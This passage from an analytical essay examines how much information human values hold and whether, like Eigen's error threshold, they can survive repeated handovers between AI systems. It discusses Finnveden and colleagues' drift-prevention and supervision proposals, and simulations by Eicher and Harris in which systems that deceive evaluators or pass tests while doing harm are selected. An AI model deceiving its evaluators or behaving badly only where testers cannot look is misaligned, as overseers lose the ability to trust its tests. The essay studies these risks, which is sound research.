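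Studies of memory suggest how much information an upbringing could add. Gwern cites 1986 work by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who tested how much people retained from reading and looking at pictures and estimated that a person holds about two billion bits in memory, or 250 megabytes. A separate calculation, based on the number of flashcards a person could learn in a lifetime, gives about 240 megabytes. Knowledge of a language seems to need only about 1.5 megabytes, most of it for the meanings of words. If people store what they learn about right and wrong in the same way, the learned part of one person's values should fit within a few hundred megabytes. But these tests may miss habits and emotional reactions, which probably matter as much to someone's values as anything they can recall.

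A complete map of one brain would include the person's values whether they came from genes or upbringing, so there would be no need to separate the two. Gwern quotes an estimate of 8,000 terabytes for such a map, based on 10¹⁵ connections at eight bytes each. This is a very loose upper limit on the information in human values, because most of the map would have nothing to do with values and the brain appears to be highly redundant.

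### Computing power shortens the description

These figures differ so much partly because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count how long a description takes to unpack. In an extreme hypothetical example from Arbital, a simple program with perhaps 100 internal states re-runs the evolution of intelligent life many billions of times and picks out a species resembling humanity. A program of that size takes only about 1,700 bits to write down, so if this one existed, human values would have very low Kolmogorov complexity.

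Nobody could use it, though, because it would need an absurd amount of computing power. It would also create and destroy a hundred billion intelligent species, which Arbital treats as a moral catastrophe in its own right. Arbital therefore counts the thesis as true if no acceptable, practical method of building AI offers a reliably knowable short specification. This claim is weaker than Arbital's mention of Kolmogorov complexity suggests, but it is more relevant to engineering, where what matters is the shortest description that a system can unpack with the computing power it has. The genome is not a usable description either, since no existing system could work out from a DNA sequence that people dislike being lied to.

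An informal estimate among alignment researchers puts a usable description of human values at between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes (100 megabytes to a terabyte). The low end is based on zookeepers. A competent one can look after an unfamiliar species with the knowledge in perhaps ten thick books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, around 100 megabytes of text. Parenting gives a similar figure, on the guess that a handful of good books, perhaps 10 megabytes, noticeably improves how well someone raises a child, and that the whole skill is about ten times larger. The high end allows for 100 large, heavily illustrated volumes on each of 100 subjects, such as medicine, ecology and sociology.

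Both ends are open to question. The high figure is probably much too high for values alone, because most of a medical textbook describes how the body works. A system would need that knowledge to act on human values, but it isn't part of those values. The low figure reflects a modest standard, since zoo animals survive but often live poorly. It also depends on a reader who already understands the language, knows how the physical world works and can tell when an animal is in distress. The estimate was meant to show how much a system would need to start learning safely, and a finished account of human values could be far larger.

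| Source of the estimate | Approximate size | What it would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical 100-state program | 200 bytes | Values, given impossible computing power |
| Knowledge of a language | 1.5 megabytes | Mostly the meanings of words |
| One person's memory | 250 megabytes | A limit on what that person has consciously learned |
| Human genome | 1–3 gigabytes | What people inherit |
| Practical books | 100 megabytes to 1 terabyte | Enough knowledge to treat people tolerably or well |
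| Map of one brain | 8,000 terabytes | Everything about one person, values included |

The range for practical books is probably the most useful one to compare with Eigen's bound, because it assumes ordinary computing power. It covers four orders of magnitude, and no one has measured anything that would narrow it. Even the low end, 800 million bits, is nearly ten thousand times the capacity of the largest known RNA virus genome, about 82,000 bits.

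### What the receiver already knows

The zookeeper's 20 books are enough only because the keeper already knows so much. Conditional description length measures this. It is the number of bits still needed to specify something when the receiver already has other information. If V stands for the values and C for a detailed model of human culture, the full description length K(V) and the conditional one K(V | C) are related by

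K(V) ≤ K(C) + K(V | C),

apart from a small constant for the instructions that join the two parts. K(C) may be enormous. But if the receiver already has C, the sender only needs to supply K(V | C).

Any two people's genomes are very similar, so a computer that already stores one can store another as a list of differences. Gwern reports that this reduces a genome from a gigabyte to about 125 megabytes, and that more sophisticated methods may reduce it to a few megabytes. He suspects that the same is true of minds. Once an average human brain had been encoded, describing a particular person might take far less additional information than the average brain did, because personality traits, opinions and tastes are correlated, and a few facts about a person predict many others.

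The number of bits needed to choose among known options grows very slowly with the number of options. If a system could already represent a million sets of values, all equally easy to select, picking one would take about 20 bits. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ sets, 333 bits would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a receiver that has already learned nearly everything it needs can acquire a gigabyte of values from less than a gigabyte of instruction.

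Present-day language models seem to be receivers of this kind. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that they learn from vast amounts of human writing early in their development, so they have to understand what people mean by helpfulness and honesty before anyone trains them to be helpful or honest. Trainers can therefore refer to concepts the model already has. By contrast, natural selection could not have made early humans want to maximise their number of descendants as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness.

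This does not refute Yudkowsky's thesis, which concerns a system that gets no data about humans beyond what its makers write into it. A model trained on human writing has, in effect, already observed humans at length, so the full description length matters less. The difficulty is then whether the model can represent the right values, and whether the instruction selects them rather than something similar. Arbital warns that examples of good and bad outcomes may never distinguish between two versions of a value. For instance, if all the examples of a good life involve conscious people, a learner cannot infer from them that consciousness is required. Carlsmith also notes that a system may understand a concept perfectly well without being motivated by it, so K(V | C) measures how much information it takes to identify the values, and making a system act on them is a further problem.

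A short instruction also depends on the receiver's model of culture. The same 20 bits would select something else in a system that organised its knowledge differently, just as a page number can point to a different passage in another edition of a book. Anyone who transmits only the short part therefore relies on the next system having learned C properly from another source.

### Do values have only a few dimensions?

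*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gives a different reason to think that values are easier to transmit than they appear. It argues that the brain had to evolve to channel motivation through a few simple signals, so that a small genetic change would have only a limited effect on behaviour. Human values would then vary along only a few dimensions, perhaps ten, and their inconsistency would be a side effect of compressing so much into so few signals. The post argues that this makes them learnable, and that values with a thousand dimensions would not be.

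The calculation uses a formula for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants by watching what they do. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved that the system will do well enough if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

Here k is the number of features of the world that the person might care about, ε is the permitted shortfall in performance (set at 0.1 in the post), and δ is the permitted chance of failure (set at 0.05). The discount factor, γ, controls how far ahead the person plans, which is about ten steps when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99. With these settings the formula gives the following numbers of demonstrations.

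| Planning horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing the number of features from 1,000 to 10 cuts the number of demonstrations required by a factor of about 177, which the post rounds to 200. According to the post, "we are doomed" if learning human values takes 20 billion demonstrations.

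That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Abbeel and Ng showed that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail, and a guarantee that covers every possible case often requires far more data than a typical case needs. The figure of 20 billion also depends about as much on the assumed planning horizon as on the complexity of values, since lengthening the horizon from ten steps to 100 multiplies the requirement by 100.

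For description length, though, the larger problem is that the formula assumes the features are already defined. The learner has to find out how much weight a person gives to friendship and to fairness, but it can already recognise both. Ten 16-bit weights take up only 160 bits, while a definition of friendship that worked in every situation might take up megabytes. In the terms used above, the calculation is about K(V | C), where C already includes all the hard definitions.

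A similar dispute arose in the comments over what happens inside language models. One commenter cited research on emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are simple. In that research, training a model to do one kind of bad thing makes it behave badly in general, and the change is often controlled by a single direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that can be stronger or weaker. The commenter suggested that if one direction controls good and bad behaviour, morality must take up very little space inside the model.

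Another commenter replied that the dial measures how good something is by standards the model has already learned, and doesn't contain those standards. The model probably also has a direction for elephants, but that doesn't mean someone could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The first commenter largely accepted this, and suggested that the model's concept of goodness lies in the many connections between that direction and everything else it has learned. He added that this concept must be limited in size, because fairly small models seem to represent goodness decently. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies eight gigabytes, which must also hold everything else it has learned.

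The reply seems right, and the eight-gigabyte limit is useful. It falls in the middle of the range for practical books, though it comes from a different kind of evidence. It is uncertain how closely the model approximates goodness, so the limit applies only to that approximation.

The post also quotes two published papers on how many dimensions human preferences have. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* searched records of which answers people preferred for the independent directions along which their preferences varied most. The method produced 2,048 directions, ranked by how much variation each explained. Among the first 100, most of those that predicted preferences well were in the first 40. *Alignment is Localized* examined how training on human preferences changes a model. Keeping four components, which accounted for about 15 percent of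 the total variation, reproduced nearly the whole effect of that training.

Both results suggest that preference training adjusts a few settings in a model that already represents the world in detail. The results fit well with a short conditional description, but they provide little evidence about the full description length, because neither study counted the information that gives those settings their meaning.

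Variation is also a poor guide to importance. Whether anyone is conscious to enjoy an outcome may matter more than anything else about it. But consciousness is never in doubt in ordinary comparisons between two answers, so it explains none of the variation, and a statistical method would not find it. The post proposes a test in which people make many paired comparisons. It predicts that if values have about ten dimensions, answers after the first 150 or so should add little. Even if the test succeeded, it would show only that ten numbers predict preferences in familiar situations.

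### Is one wrong digit fatal?

In Eigen's formula, a longer sequence can survive if some changes to it do no harm, so how much error human values can tolerate matters as much as their length. Yudkowsky thinks they tolerate little. He points out that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90 percent similar to him. MIRI repeats this comparison, calls the problem the fragility of value, and gives the example of an alien species that shares nearly all human values but hardly ever gets bored. Such a species might spend most of its resources replaying a single wonderful experience with trivial variations. Arbital adds that a system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of happiness might produce none of the value instead of 95 percent, for instance if the missing part specified that someone has to be conscious to enjoy it.

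Most practical knowledge tolerates small errors better than a telephone number does, where one wrong digit reaches an unrelated person. Medicine has some rules that are fatal to get wrong, such as which substances are poisons, and a much larger number of details that affect only comfort or rare cases. In an aircraft, a fault in the engines matters more than one in the galley. Good parents make mistakes constantly, and their children usually turn out well. Someone who agreed with only 90 percent of good advice on raising children might be a bad parent, but agreeing with 99 percent would probably make a good parent, and 99.99 percent a perfect one. If human values are like this, they consist of a small set of essentials and a large body of detail, and a description that is 99.9 percent correct might be good enough.

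How much can be lost depends on where the errors fall. Suppose, for illustration, that the values take a billion bits, of which 1 percent are essential. If 0.1 percent of all the bits change at random, about 10,000 essential bits will change. Having a small set of essentials therefore helps only if they are protected, either by more careful checking or by repetition. Human writing does repeat the essentials. Thousands of books make it clear that poisoning people is wrong, while far fewer discuss who should inherit a disputed painting.

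Repetition also explains much of the disagreement. The shortest possible description contains no repetition, since any repeated part could be shortened. Each bit then carries information found nowhere else, and changing one may change the meaning completely. A shelf of parenting books repeats so much that it can lose many pages before anything important disappears. Highly compressed values therefore resemble the telephone number, while values as people write them down resemble the bookshelf. The 20-bit instruction from the earlier example is also like a telephone number, because a single wrong bit would select a different set of values. QT45, the 45-nucleotide copying ribozyme, has a similar weakness, since most errors harm it.

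MIRI expects the programmers' own flaws to matter less if the AI is instructed to take its values from humanity. If two teams both implemented this instruction correctly, it would hardly matter that one team was 20 percent kinder, because neither system would get its values from its team. But the instruction itself would still have to be correct.

### Small errors under strong optimisation

How bad an error is also depends on how hard a system pushes towards its goal. Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) sets out the best argument he has found for fragility, known as extremal Goodhart. Two goals may agree closely across ordinary situations because those situations are fairly similar. A powerful system searches a much wider range of possibilities, including very strange ones, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the outcome that scores highest on the slightly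 wrong goal will be no better by the correct goal than a random arrangement of matter, and most such arrangements contain nothing that anyone would value.

He does not regard this as a proof, because it doesn't show when or why the agreement breaks down. He also mentions an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference: they mostly remove one component of value entirely, such as boredom or consciousness, whereas a real error might give a component slightly too much or too little weight.

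A toy calculation shows how much worse it can be to lose a value than to get its weight slightly wrong. Suppose a system divides all its resources between two goods, in shares x and y, and the true value of the result is √(xy), so that neither good is worth anything without the other. The best division is half and half. A system that weighted the goods 55 to 45 and divided its resources in those proportions would still achieve 99.5 percent of the possible value. If the second good were missing from its values altogether, it would spend everything on the first and achieve nothing.

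Other changes to the example make the loss smaller. If the value were √x + √y, so that each good was worth something alone, the system that had lost one of them would still achieve about 71 percent of the maximum value. If the system started from an equal division and could move only a tenth of the resources, it would achieve 98 percent even under the original rule. So whether a small error is a disaster depends on whether it distorts a value or deletes it, whether the other values can make up for the loss, and how much power the system has to rearrange things. In Yudkowsky's examples, a value is deleted, the others can't make up for it, and the system has great power. Those conditions may be realistic for a superintelligent system with free rein, but they don't hold for every system with slightly wrong values.

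Carlsmith offers another reason to doubt that any small difference in values ruins everything under strong optimisation. The argument would apply to people as well as machines, because people's values also differ. Some of his friends think a future of endless identical bliss would be excellent, though Yudkowsky treats it as an example of value destroyed. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness agree on most everyday questions with those who want only to minimise suffering, but at the extreme, the first group would fill the universe with joy and the second might prefer it empty. If the argument is right, most people's ideal futures would be worthless to everyone else. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and thinks that many people, given that kind of power, would do far better than a machine with arbitrary goals. He concedes that the assumption that people would converge after enough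 reflection is a convenient one, and that no one has shown they would.

In the later essay, Carlsmith grants the fragility argument for systems that pursue long-term goals of their own with extreme force. He thinks that developers should avoid building such systems, and that following instructions safely tolerates more error. He compares this to recognising cats in photographs. A program with a somewhat inhuman concept of a cat can still label nearly every photograph correctly, including unfamiliar ones. If it had to produce the most catlike image possible, the same flaws might dominate the result. Honesty could work like recognition, because an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action. An AI system with a slightly odd concept of honesty might rule out nearly the same actions.

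Carlsmith has not shown that this would hold for very capable systems. He accepts that a system looking for a way around a prohibition might find a case where its odd concept differs from the human one. Such a system would also have to be far more reliable than one that labels photographs, and he calls relying on such motives in systems smarter than humans extremely dangerous. But he points out that the existing arguments for fragility are about goals, and that he has seen no comparable argument that slightly altered rules of conduct usually lead to disaster.

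## Does Eigen's bound apply to values passed between AI systems?

The low estimate for a usable description of human values is 800 million bits. At a σ of 10, Eigen's bound would let selection maintain that much information only if fewer than about three bits in a billion changed at each copying. Computers routinely copy files more accurately than that, but nobody has shown that values survive the training of a new system with comparable accuracy. The answer therefore depends on how the values pass from one system to the next, and on whether anything favours the systems that still have them.

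### Matching the terms

None of the rough counterparts to Eigen's quantities fits exactly.

| In Eigen's model | For AI systems | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Length, L | Number of separate details in the values | Trained systems do not store values as a list of separate items |
| Copying error rate, u | Chance that one detail changes at a handover | Errors may share a cause or all lean the same way |
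| Master sequence | The intended values | People disagree about what to intend, and several versions may be acceptable |
| Selective advantage, σ | How many successors a system with intact values has for each one that an altered system has | Developers and customers often choose systems for other reasons |
| Population of strands | All the systems descended from the original | There may be only one line, with no competitors |

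If the successor learns about human culture from human writing, as its predecessor did, the relevant length is only that of the conditional description, K(V | C). Errors are also harder to define for values than for genes. A nucleotide is either right or wrong, whereas a system's concern for privacy might weaken by a tenth, so any error rate for values depends on how large a change counts as an error. Eigen could ignore mutations that restore the original sequence, because chance rarely produces them, but developers who notice a change in a system's values can reverse it on purpose.

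*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) combines the three quantities into the Eigen number, uL/ln σ, which must be below 1 for selection to maintain a sequence. The numerator is the average number of errors per copy, and the denominator is the number that selection can offset. The numerator is close to zero if values are copied exactly, but could be large if they are relearned. If intact values bring no advantage, σ is 1 and the denominator is zero.

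### Copying a file exactly

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI could preserve complicated values almost without loss. They imagine an institution run by AI systems that can do any job as well and as cheaply as a person, and ask how long its values could last. Written rules would leave too many cases open. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. The institution could instead store whole AI systems that had spent a long time learning what its founders meant, and consult them about new cases.

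Such a file would be huge, but its size matters little. The simplest way to protect it is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 percent. The risk falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

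Error-correcting codes do the same job with much less repetition. According to the noisy-channel theorem, every unreliable channel has a capacity, the amount of information it can carry per transmitted bit. If the sender stays below that capacity and encodes the message in long enough blocks, they can make the chance of any error in the decoded message as small as they like. A channel that flips 1 percent of bits at random has a capacity of about 0.92, so a message of a million bits needs only about 1.09 million transmitted bits. At the same error rate and a σ of 10, Eigen's bound limits a genome to 230 nucleotides.

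The two results don't conflict, because the theorem assumes an accurate decoder, which lets the receiver correct errors before passing the message on. An RNA strand has no decoder, so each error passes to the next copy. The theorem doesn't show how to construct good codes, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern codes come close to the theoretical limit.

A computer can also make mistakes while calculating, and these could build up over a long computation. Engineers can prevent this by splitting the work into steps, running each step on several pieces of hardware, and passing on the most common result. If r pieces of hardware reduce the chance of a wrong step to e^(−cr), for some constant c, a computation of w steps will contain about w·e^(−cr) wrong ones. To keep that number fixed, r needs to grow only as fast as log w, so the whole computation takes about w log w steps instead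 of w. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the number of repetitions per step. Finnveden and colleagues add that ordinary hardware is so reliable that engineers rarely need to do this.

These methods require the information to be digital and the errors to be independent. Nearly all AI systems already run on digital hardware, which can also imitate an analogue machine to any desired precision. Independence is a reasonable assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents. If a meteorite hits a computer, no code stored on it will save the data, but copies in many distant places would survive. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy all the copies. A program can check whether any two files match exactly without interpreting their contents.

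Eigen's bound is therefore no obstacle to passing on an unchanged file. But a successor system will differ from the original, because people will want it to know more and work better. Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction does not protect against changes that result from correct processing. A system has to learn about the world to act in it, and what it learns may alter its values even if every bit is copied correctly.

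The difficulty would be smaller if an AI system kept its values in a separate file that learning didn't change, since the file could be copied exactly to each successor. Finnveden and colleagues think such a design may be possible. But they point out that human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the values of AI systems may be too. A separate file would also have to refer to concepts stored elsewhere in the system. If the system revised its idea of what a person is, a rule that protects persons would have a different effect even if its wording stayed the same.

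### Relearning the values

A redesigned successor has to acquire its values through training, and its internal workings may look nothing like its predecessor's. Someone therefore has to judge whether it would act on the intended values. This is much harder than checking that the two systems' files match, which would be useless here because the files should differ.

Errors at this kind of handover are unlikely to be independent. If a company trains five successors on the same examples, and those examples omit an important situation, all five may learn the same mistake. A majority vote among them would then confirm it. Finnveden and colleagues recommend votes among many AI systems, but only against drift that is effectively random.

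Errors also add up faster when they lean in one direction. If each handover moves the weight a system gives to honesty by one point, up or down at random, the weight will typically be about 10 points from the original after 100 handovers. If every handover lowers it by one point, it will be 100 points below the original. A training method that consistently rewards agreeable answers over honest ones would cause this steady downward drift.

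The quality of the teaching may change as well. In living cells, ribosomes build proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. A faulty ribosome can therefore build an even worse one, even though the DNA instructions are intact. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes two outcomes that biologists found when modelling this process. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level, as it does in healthy cells. Otherwise, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses.

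A simple rule can produce both outcomes. Suppose that each handover adds new errors amounting to 1 percent of the values and multiplies existing errors by b. If b is 0.5, because each successor corrects half of its predecessor's errors, the total settles at 2 percent. If b is 1.1, because a flawed system also teaches its successor less accurately, the total reaches about 16 percent after ten handovers and keeps growing. The threshold is b = 1 regardless of the length of the description, so Eigen's formula would not capture it.

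Kowald writes about spacecraft that build copies of themselves at each star they reach. In his example, every copy loses 5 percent of its parent's function, and copying stops once function falls to 10 percent. The line ends after 45 generations, even though the construction plans in the computers remain perfect. He assumed this steady decline rather than deriving it, so the figure of 45 is only an illustration. But his distinction between intact plans and declining function also applies to AI. A developer could preserve a written statement of values perfectly while the systems that interpret it and train their successors get steadily worse at both tasks.

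### A million details and ten handovers

Even when errors are independent, people can reasonably disagree about whether the values have survived. Suppose a set of values consists of a million independent details, each with a one-in-a-million chance of changing at a handover. The chance that all of them survive one handover is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, and the chance that all of them survive ten is about 0.005 percent. Yet each detail has a 99.999 percent chance of surviving all ten, so on average only ten details out of a million are lost.

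Copying errors would almost certainly destroy the values if they resemble a telephone number, where one wrong digit spoils everything, but would have almost no effect if they resemble a shelf of books on raising children, where the advice survives a few misprints.

| Standard | Chance of meeting it after ten handovers |
|---|---|
| All million details intact | 0.005% |
| No more than 10 details lost | 58% |
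| No more than 20 details lost | 99.8% |
| All of 10,000 essential details intact | 90% |
| All of 100 essential details intact | 99.9% |

The last two rows allow any number of losses among the other details. They show how much depends on the size of the essential part, which nobody has measured. They also assume that the essentials are no more likely to change than anything else.

Losses also accumulate over time. At this error rate, it would take about 10,000 handovers to lose 1 percent of the details, compared with ten at an error rate of one in a thousand.

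Correlated errors make a perfect record more likely, but they make losses much larger when something does go wrong. Suppose a million details can change only in blocks of 1,000, and each block has a one-in-a-million chance of changing at each handover. After ten handovers, the average loss is ten details, the same as if each detail changed independently, but the chance of losing none rises from 0.005 percent to 99 percent. If all million details change together or not at all, it rises to 99.999 percent. An average survival rate is therefore not enough to rule out a small risk of losing everything.

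### What selection would maintain

In this example, a single line of systems loses details at every handover, and nothing removes the altered versions. Eigen's bound applies when intact and altered versions compete. With a million details and an error rate of one in a million, the Eigen number is 1/ln σ, so selection could maintain all of them indefinitely if σ were above about 2.7. If intact values gave a system only a 1 percent advantage, selection could maintain about 10,000 details.

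With no selective advantage (σ = 1), selection cannot maintain any information. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) calls this condition the drift phase, in which sequences change at random and lose the information they held. If σ is below 1, a sequence becomes rarer even when it is copied perfectly. Suppose that customers slightly prefer systems that flatter them, so that honest systems have only 90 percent as many successors as flattering ones. If honest systems make up 99 percent of the population at the start, they will be in the minority after 44 rounds, even with no copying errors. An honest system's file could still be intact in an archive, but fewer people would be using it.

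Being digital would not exempt AI systems from the bound if random changes went uncorrected. In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, Musso and Feverati (2011) let populations of 300 simple computer programs evolve for 50,000 generations. Programs scored points for how closely their output matched a target pattern. In each generation, the computer occasionally added inactive code to a program and changed some of its instructions at random. It then compared the programs in pairs and kept two copies of the better one and none of the worse.

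At each mutation rate, selection could maintain only a limited amount of active code, and the populations evolved towards that limit. Inactive code did not count towards it, because changes to that code did no harm. Since a winner leaves two copies where the average program leaves one, σ is about 2, and Eigen's formula would put the limit at very roughly 0.69/u instructions. Musso and Feverati's mathematical analysis suggests that the result comes from mutation and selection in general and depends little on the kind of program they used. The bound does not apply to files, because computers correct copying errors, but it can apply to relearned values, which have no such correction unless somebody provides it.

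Developers can select for intact values by training several candidates and discarding those that fail a test of their values. If 90 percent of intact candidates pass and 10 percent of altered ones do, the test gives intact values a σ of 9. But a candidate with one detail in a million altered would pass nearly any test that an intact one passed, so σ would be very close to 1. Testing can therefore remove large changes much more easily than small ones.

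A test may also favour the wrong systems. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated models that each held a set of beliefs. Each belief had two numbers, one for how well it scored on an alignment test and one for how much good it did. Models that scored better contributed more to the next generation, and the good their beliefs did had no direct effect. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but scores well.

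Deceptive beliefs were expected to make up 25 percent of the total at the start. They ended at 35 percent when test scores were unrelated to real value, and at zero when the two matched perfectly. Selecting more strongly for high scores made the population settle sooner but hardly changed where it settled. This fits the argument about σ, because stronger selection cannot maintain a quality that the test doesn't measure.

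Another set of simulations began with three groups of beliefs, which Eicher labels benign, neutral and deceptive. Even when the deceptive group supplied only 10 percent of the beliefs, 32 percent of the final population was deceptive. The true increase may be smaller, because some beliefs from the neutral group also do slight harm and score well, so the starting share was probably above 10 percent. In the most complex simulations, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed over time and the models could mutate. The simulations show how repeated testing can spread harmful traits, but they reduce values to pairs of numbers, so the percentages can't be used to predict what would happen in real systems.

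### A model of AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) drops the assumption that changes are small and random. An AI system might design a successor very different from itself, and would probably never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore treats the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors. Humans don't control these probabilities, but they do control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing power they give to each program's descendants.

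Fitness need not rise in such a world, because each program might have only one possible successor, less fit than itself. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average rate at which a program's whole line of descendants multiplies, so a mediocre program with good successors will eventually beat a very fit one with poor successors.

Harris proves a firmer result by also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges to the highest level that any program can reach, and locked copies take over the population.

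For example, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10 and η is 0.1. An unlocked program of fitness 10 loses at least a tenth of its offspring to the locked group, so the unlocked part of its line multiplies by at most 9 per generation. Locked programs with a fitness above 9.5 multiply by more than 9.5. Everything else multiplies by at most 9.5, so it shrinks as a share of the total. The same argument works for any level between 9 and 10, so the population's fitness gets arbitrarily close to 10.

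Eigen's bound does not appear in this model, which has neither a length nor an error rate per unit, but a condition similar to his survival condition does. Harris also considers a weaker assumption, in which each program has a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run growth rate is then at least η times the highest fitness, just as a master sequence multiplies at σQ, its advantage times the chance of a perfect copy. Locking raises that chance to 1 after the first step, which removes any limit on length. Selection then determines which locked copies prevail.

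Selection acts on fitness, which may have little to do with human values. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, and programs pass on the two traits independently. Both traits then rise to their highest reachable levels. For example, if capability can add up to 10 and deception up to 3, the population converges on a total fitness of 13. A fully capable but honest program has a fitness of 10, so its σ against the dominant programs is about 0.77, and it would disappear from use even if it were copied exactly.

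Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, because fooling people would then bring no reward. He accepts that systems might still exploit flaws in the tests, as deceptive beliefs do in Eicher's simulations. The proposal is also harder to apply to values than to capability, because there is no objective score for good values. High average fitness also would not make the population safe if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

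Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. The programs do not communicate, form alliances, merge their code or adapt their designs to what humans and other programs do, and humans keep control of computing power throughout. The results are proofs about this simplified world, and developers would have to create the locking condition.

### Going back to the original

RNA strands on the early Earth could only be copied from other recent copies, so errors accumulated, but AI developers can keep the original. If every successor learns its values from an archived original instead of from its predecessor, it has only the errors of one handover. With a million details and an error rate of one in a million, each successor loses one detail on average, in any generation. At an error rate of 1 percent, a chain of 100 handovers would preserve about 37 percent of the details, while learning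 from the archive would preserve 99 percent. This requires no selection, so σ doesn't affect accuracy, although it still affects how widely people use the resulting systems.

Language models already do something similar when they learn about culture afresh from human writing. The protection weakens if more of their training text comes from earlier models.

An archive becomes less useful as systems change, because a successor with very different concepts may misread an archived system's values even if the archive is perfect. If the error rate rises in proportion to the number of generations since the original, learning from the archive loses about as much of the original values as copying them through every generation.

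Finnveden and colleagues would deal with this by running the original system again and asking it to judge new situations. It would not have drifted while switched off. But it would first need to learn about the modern world, and that could change its values. They suggest starting several copies, telling each about the situation in a different way, and letting the copies compare their conclusions. If a copy's verdict depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, something has probably gone wrong. A decision that the original would firmly reject after hearing a fair summary is another warning sign.

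For everyday work, they propose that less experienced but well-tested systems supervise those that have learned more, and that the institution often reset systems to an earlier state. A new design would be only slightly more capable than the systems testing it, and several testers would check each of its decisions. They admit that a system might recognise situations its testers could never create, and behave badly only in those. To guard against this, they propose constant supervision and tools for reading a system's internal calculations. They also warn that resetting and testing could seriously harm AI systems that have moral status.

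Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. They are noticeably less confident of this than of their claim about storing information. The argument also assumes that people have already learned to build AI systems with the goals they intend, and that the institution, unlike a company racing to release its next model, is powerful enough to ignore competitors and pay for slow, expensive checks. Such an institution might halt research in philosophy or technology to avoid questions it couldn't answer from its values.

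Kowald's argument about spacecraft suggests how competition might affect copying accuracy. More accurate copying requires more checks, which take time and equipment. He argues that designers who want results within their own lifetimes would choose a cheaper, faster design, even though it would eventually fail. The argument is weaker for AI, because generations of AI systems may follow one another within months, so the people who skipped the checks could suffer the consequences themselves. But it still gives a reason to expect less checking than is technically possible.

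### Can copying be too exact?

Perfect preservation is desirable only if the values are already right. In *Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes*, Nilsson and Snoad (1999) studied a version of Eigen's model in which the best sequence changes by a single unit at regular intervals. A population with too many copying errors loses the best sequence, as in Eigen's original model, but one with too few also fails, because almost none of its members already have the new best sequence when the change comes.

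In one example, the sequence has 50 units, σ is 5 and the best sequence changes every two generations. Copying has to be at least 98.8 percent accurate per unit, compared with 96.8 percent if the best sequence never changed, but no more than about 99.97 percent accurate to keep up with the changes. The upper limit is approximately 1 − e^(−(σ−1)τ), where τ is the number of generations between changes. This limit approaches 100 percent very quickly as changes become rarer. When (σ − 1)τ is 50, an error rate of one in 10²² would be enough to keep up.

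The upper limit on copying accuracy does not depend on sequence length, but longer sequences need more accurate copying, so the workable range narrows as sequences grow. The range disappears when the best sequence changes very quickly and selection is weak. If the best sequence changes every generation, σ must be at least 7.8 for a sequence of 50 units and 25.9 for a sequence of a billion. If it changes every 50 generations, σ must be at least 1.1 and 1.5, respectively.

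Many people's values have changed in ways they would not want to reverse. An exact copy of the values that prevailed in Europe in 1700 would have included widespread acceptance of slavery. But moral progress is not a reason for AI developers to tolerate copying errors. Evolution needs errors because it has no other source of new variants, whereas people can copy their present values exactly and still change them deliberately if they find good reasons.

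Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution of this kind, which resists every change except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They warn that most of their methods for preventing drift would also prevent changes that people might welcome. Developers would have to decide in advance which kinds of change to allow, and their successors would need some way to tell a considered improvement from an error. In Nilsson and Snoad's model, the improved sequence is easy to recognize because it immediately multiplies faster, but better values may not have that advantage.

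## What happens to values when one model trains another?

Developers already use AI models to train other models, so researchers can measure some of what goes wrong at a handover. The usual method is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In most experiments the student is already a finished general-purpose model and gets only fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrower set of examples. The experiments follow single traits rather than a whole set of human values. One such trait is a habit of refusing dangerous requests, and another is a "liking" for owls, which means only that the model names them more often than other animals. These experiments still give some idea of how much is lost at a handover and whether the losses are independent of one another, as Eigen assumed.

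### Learning a preference from numbers

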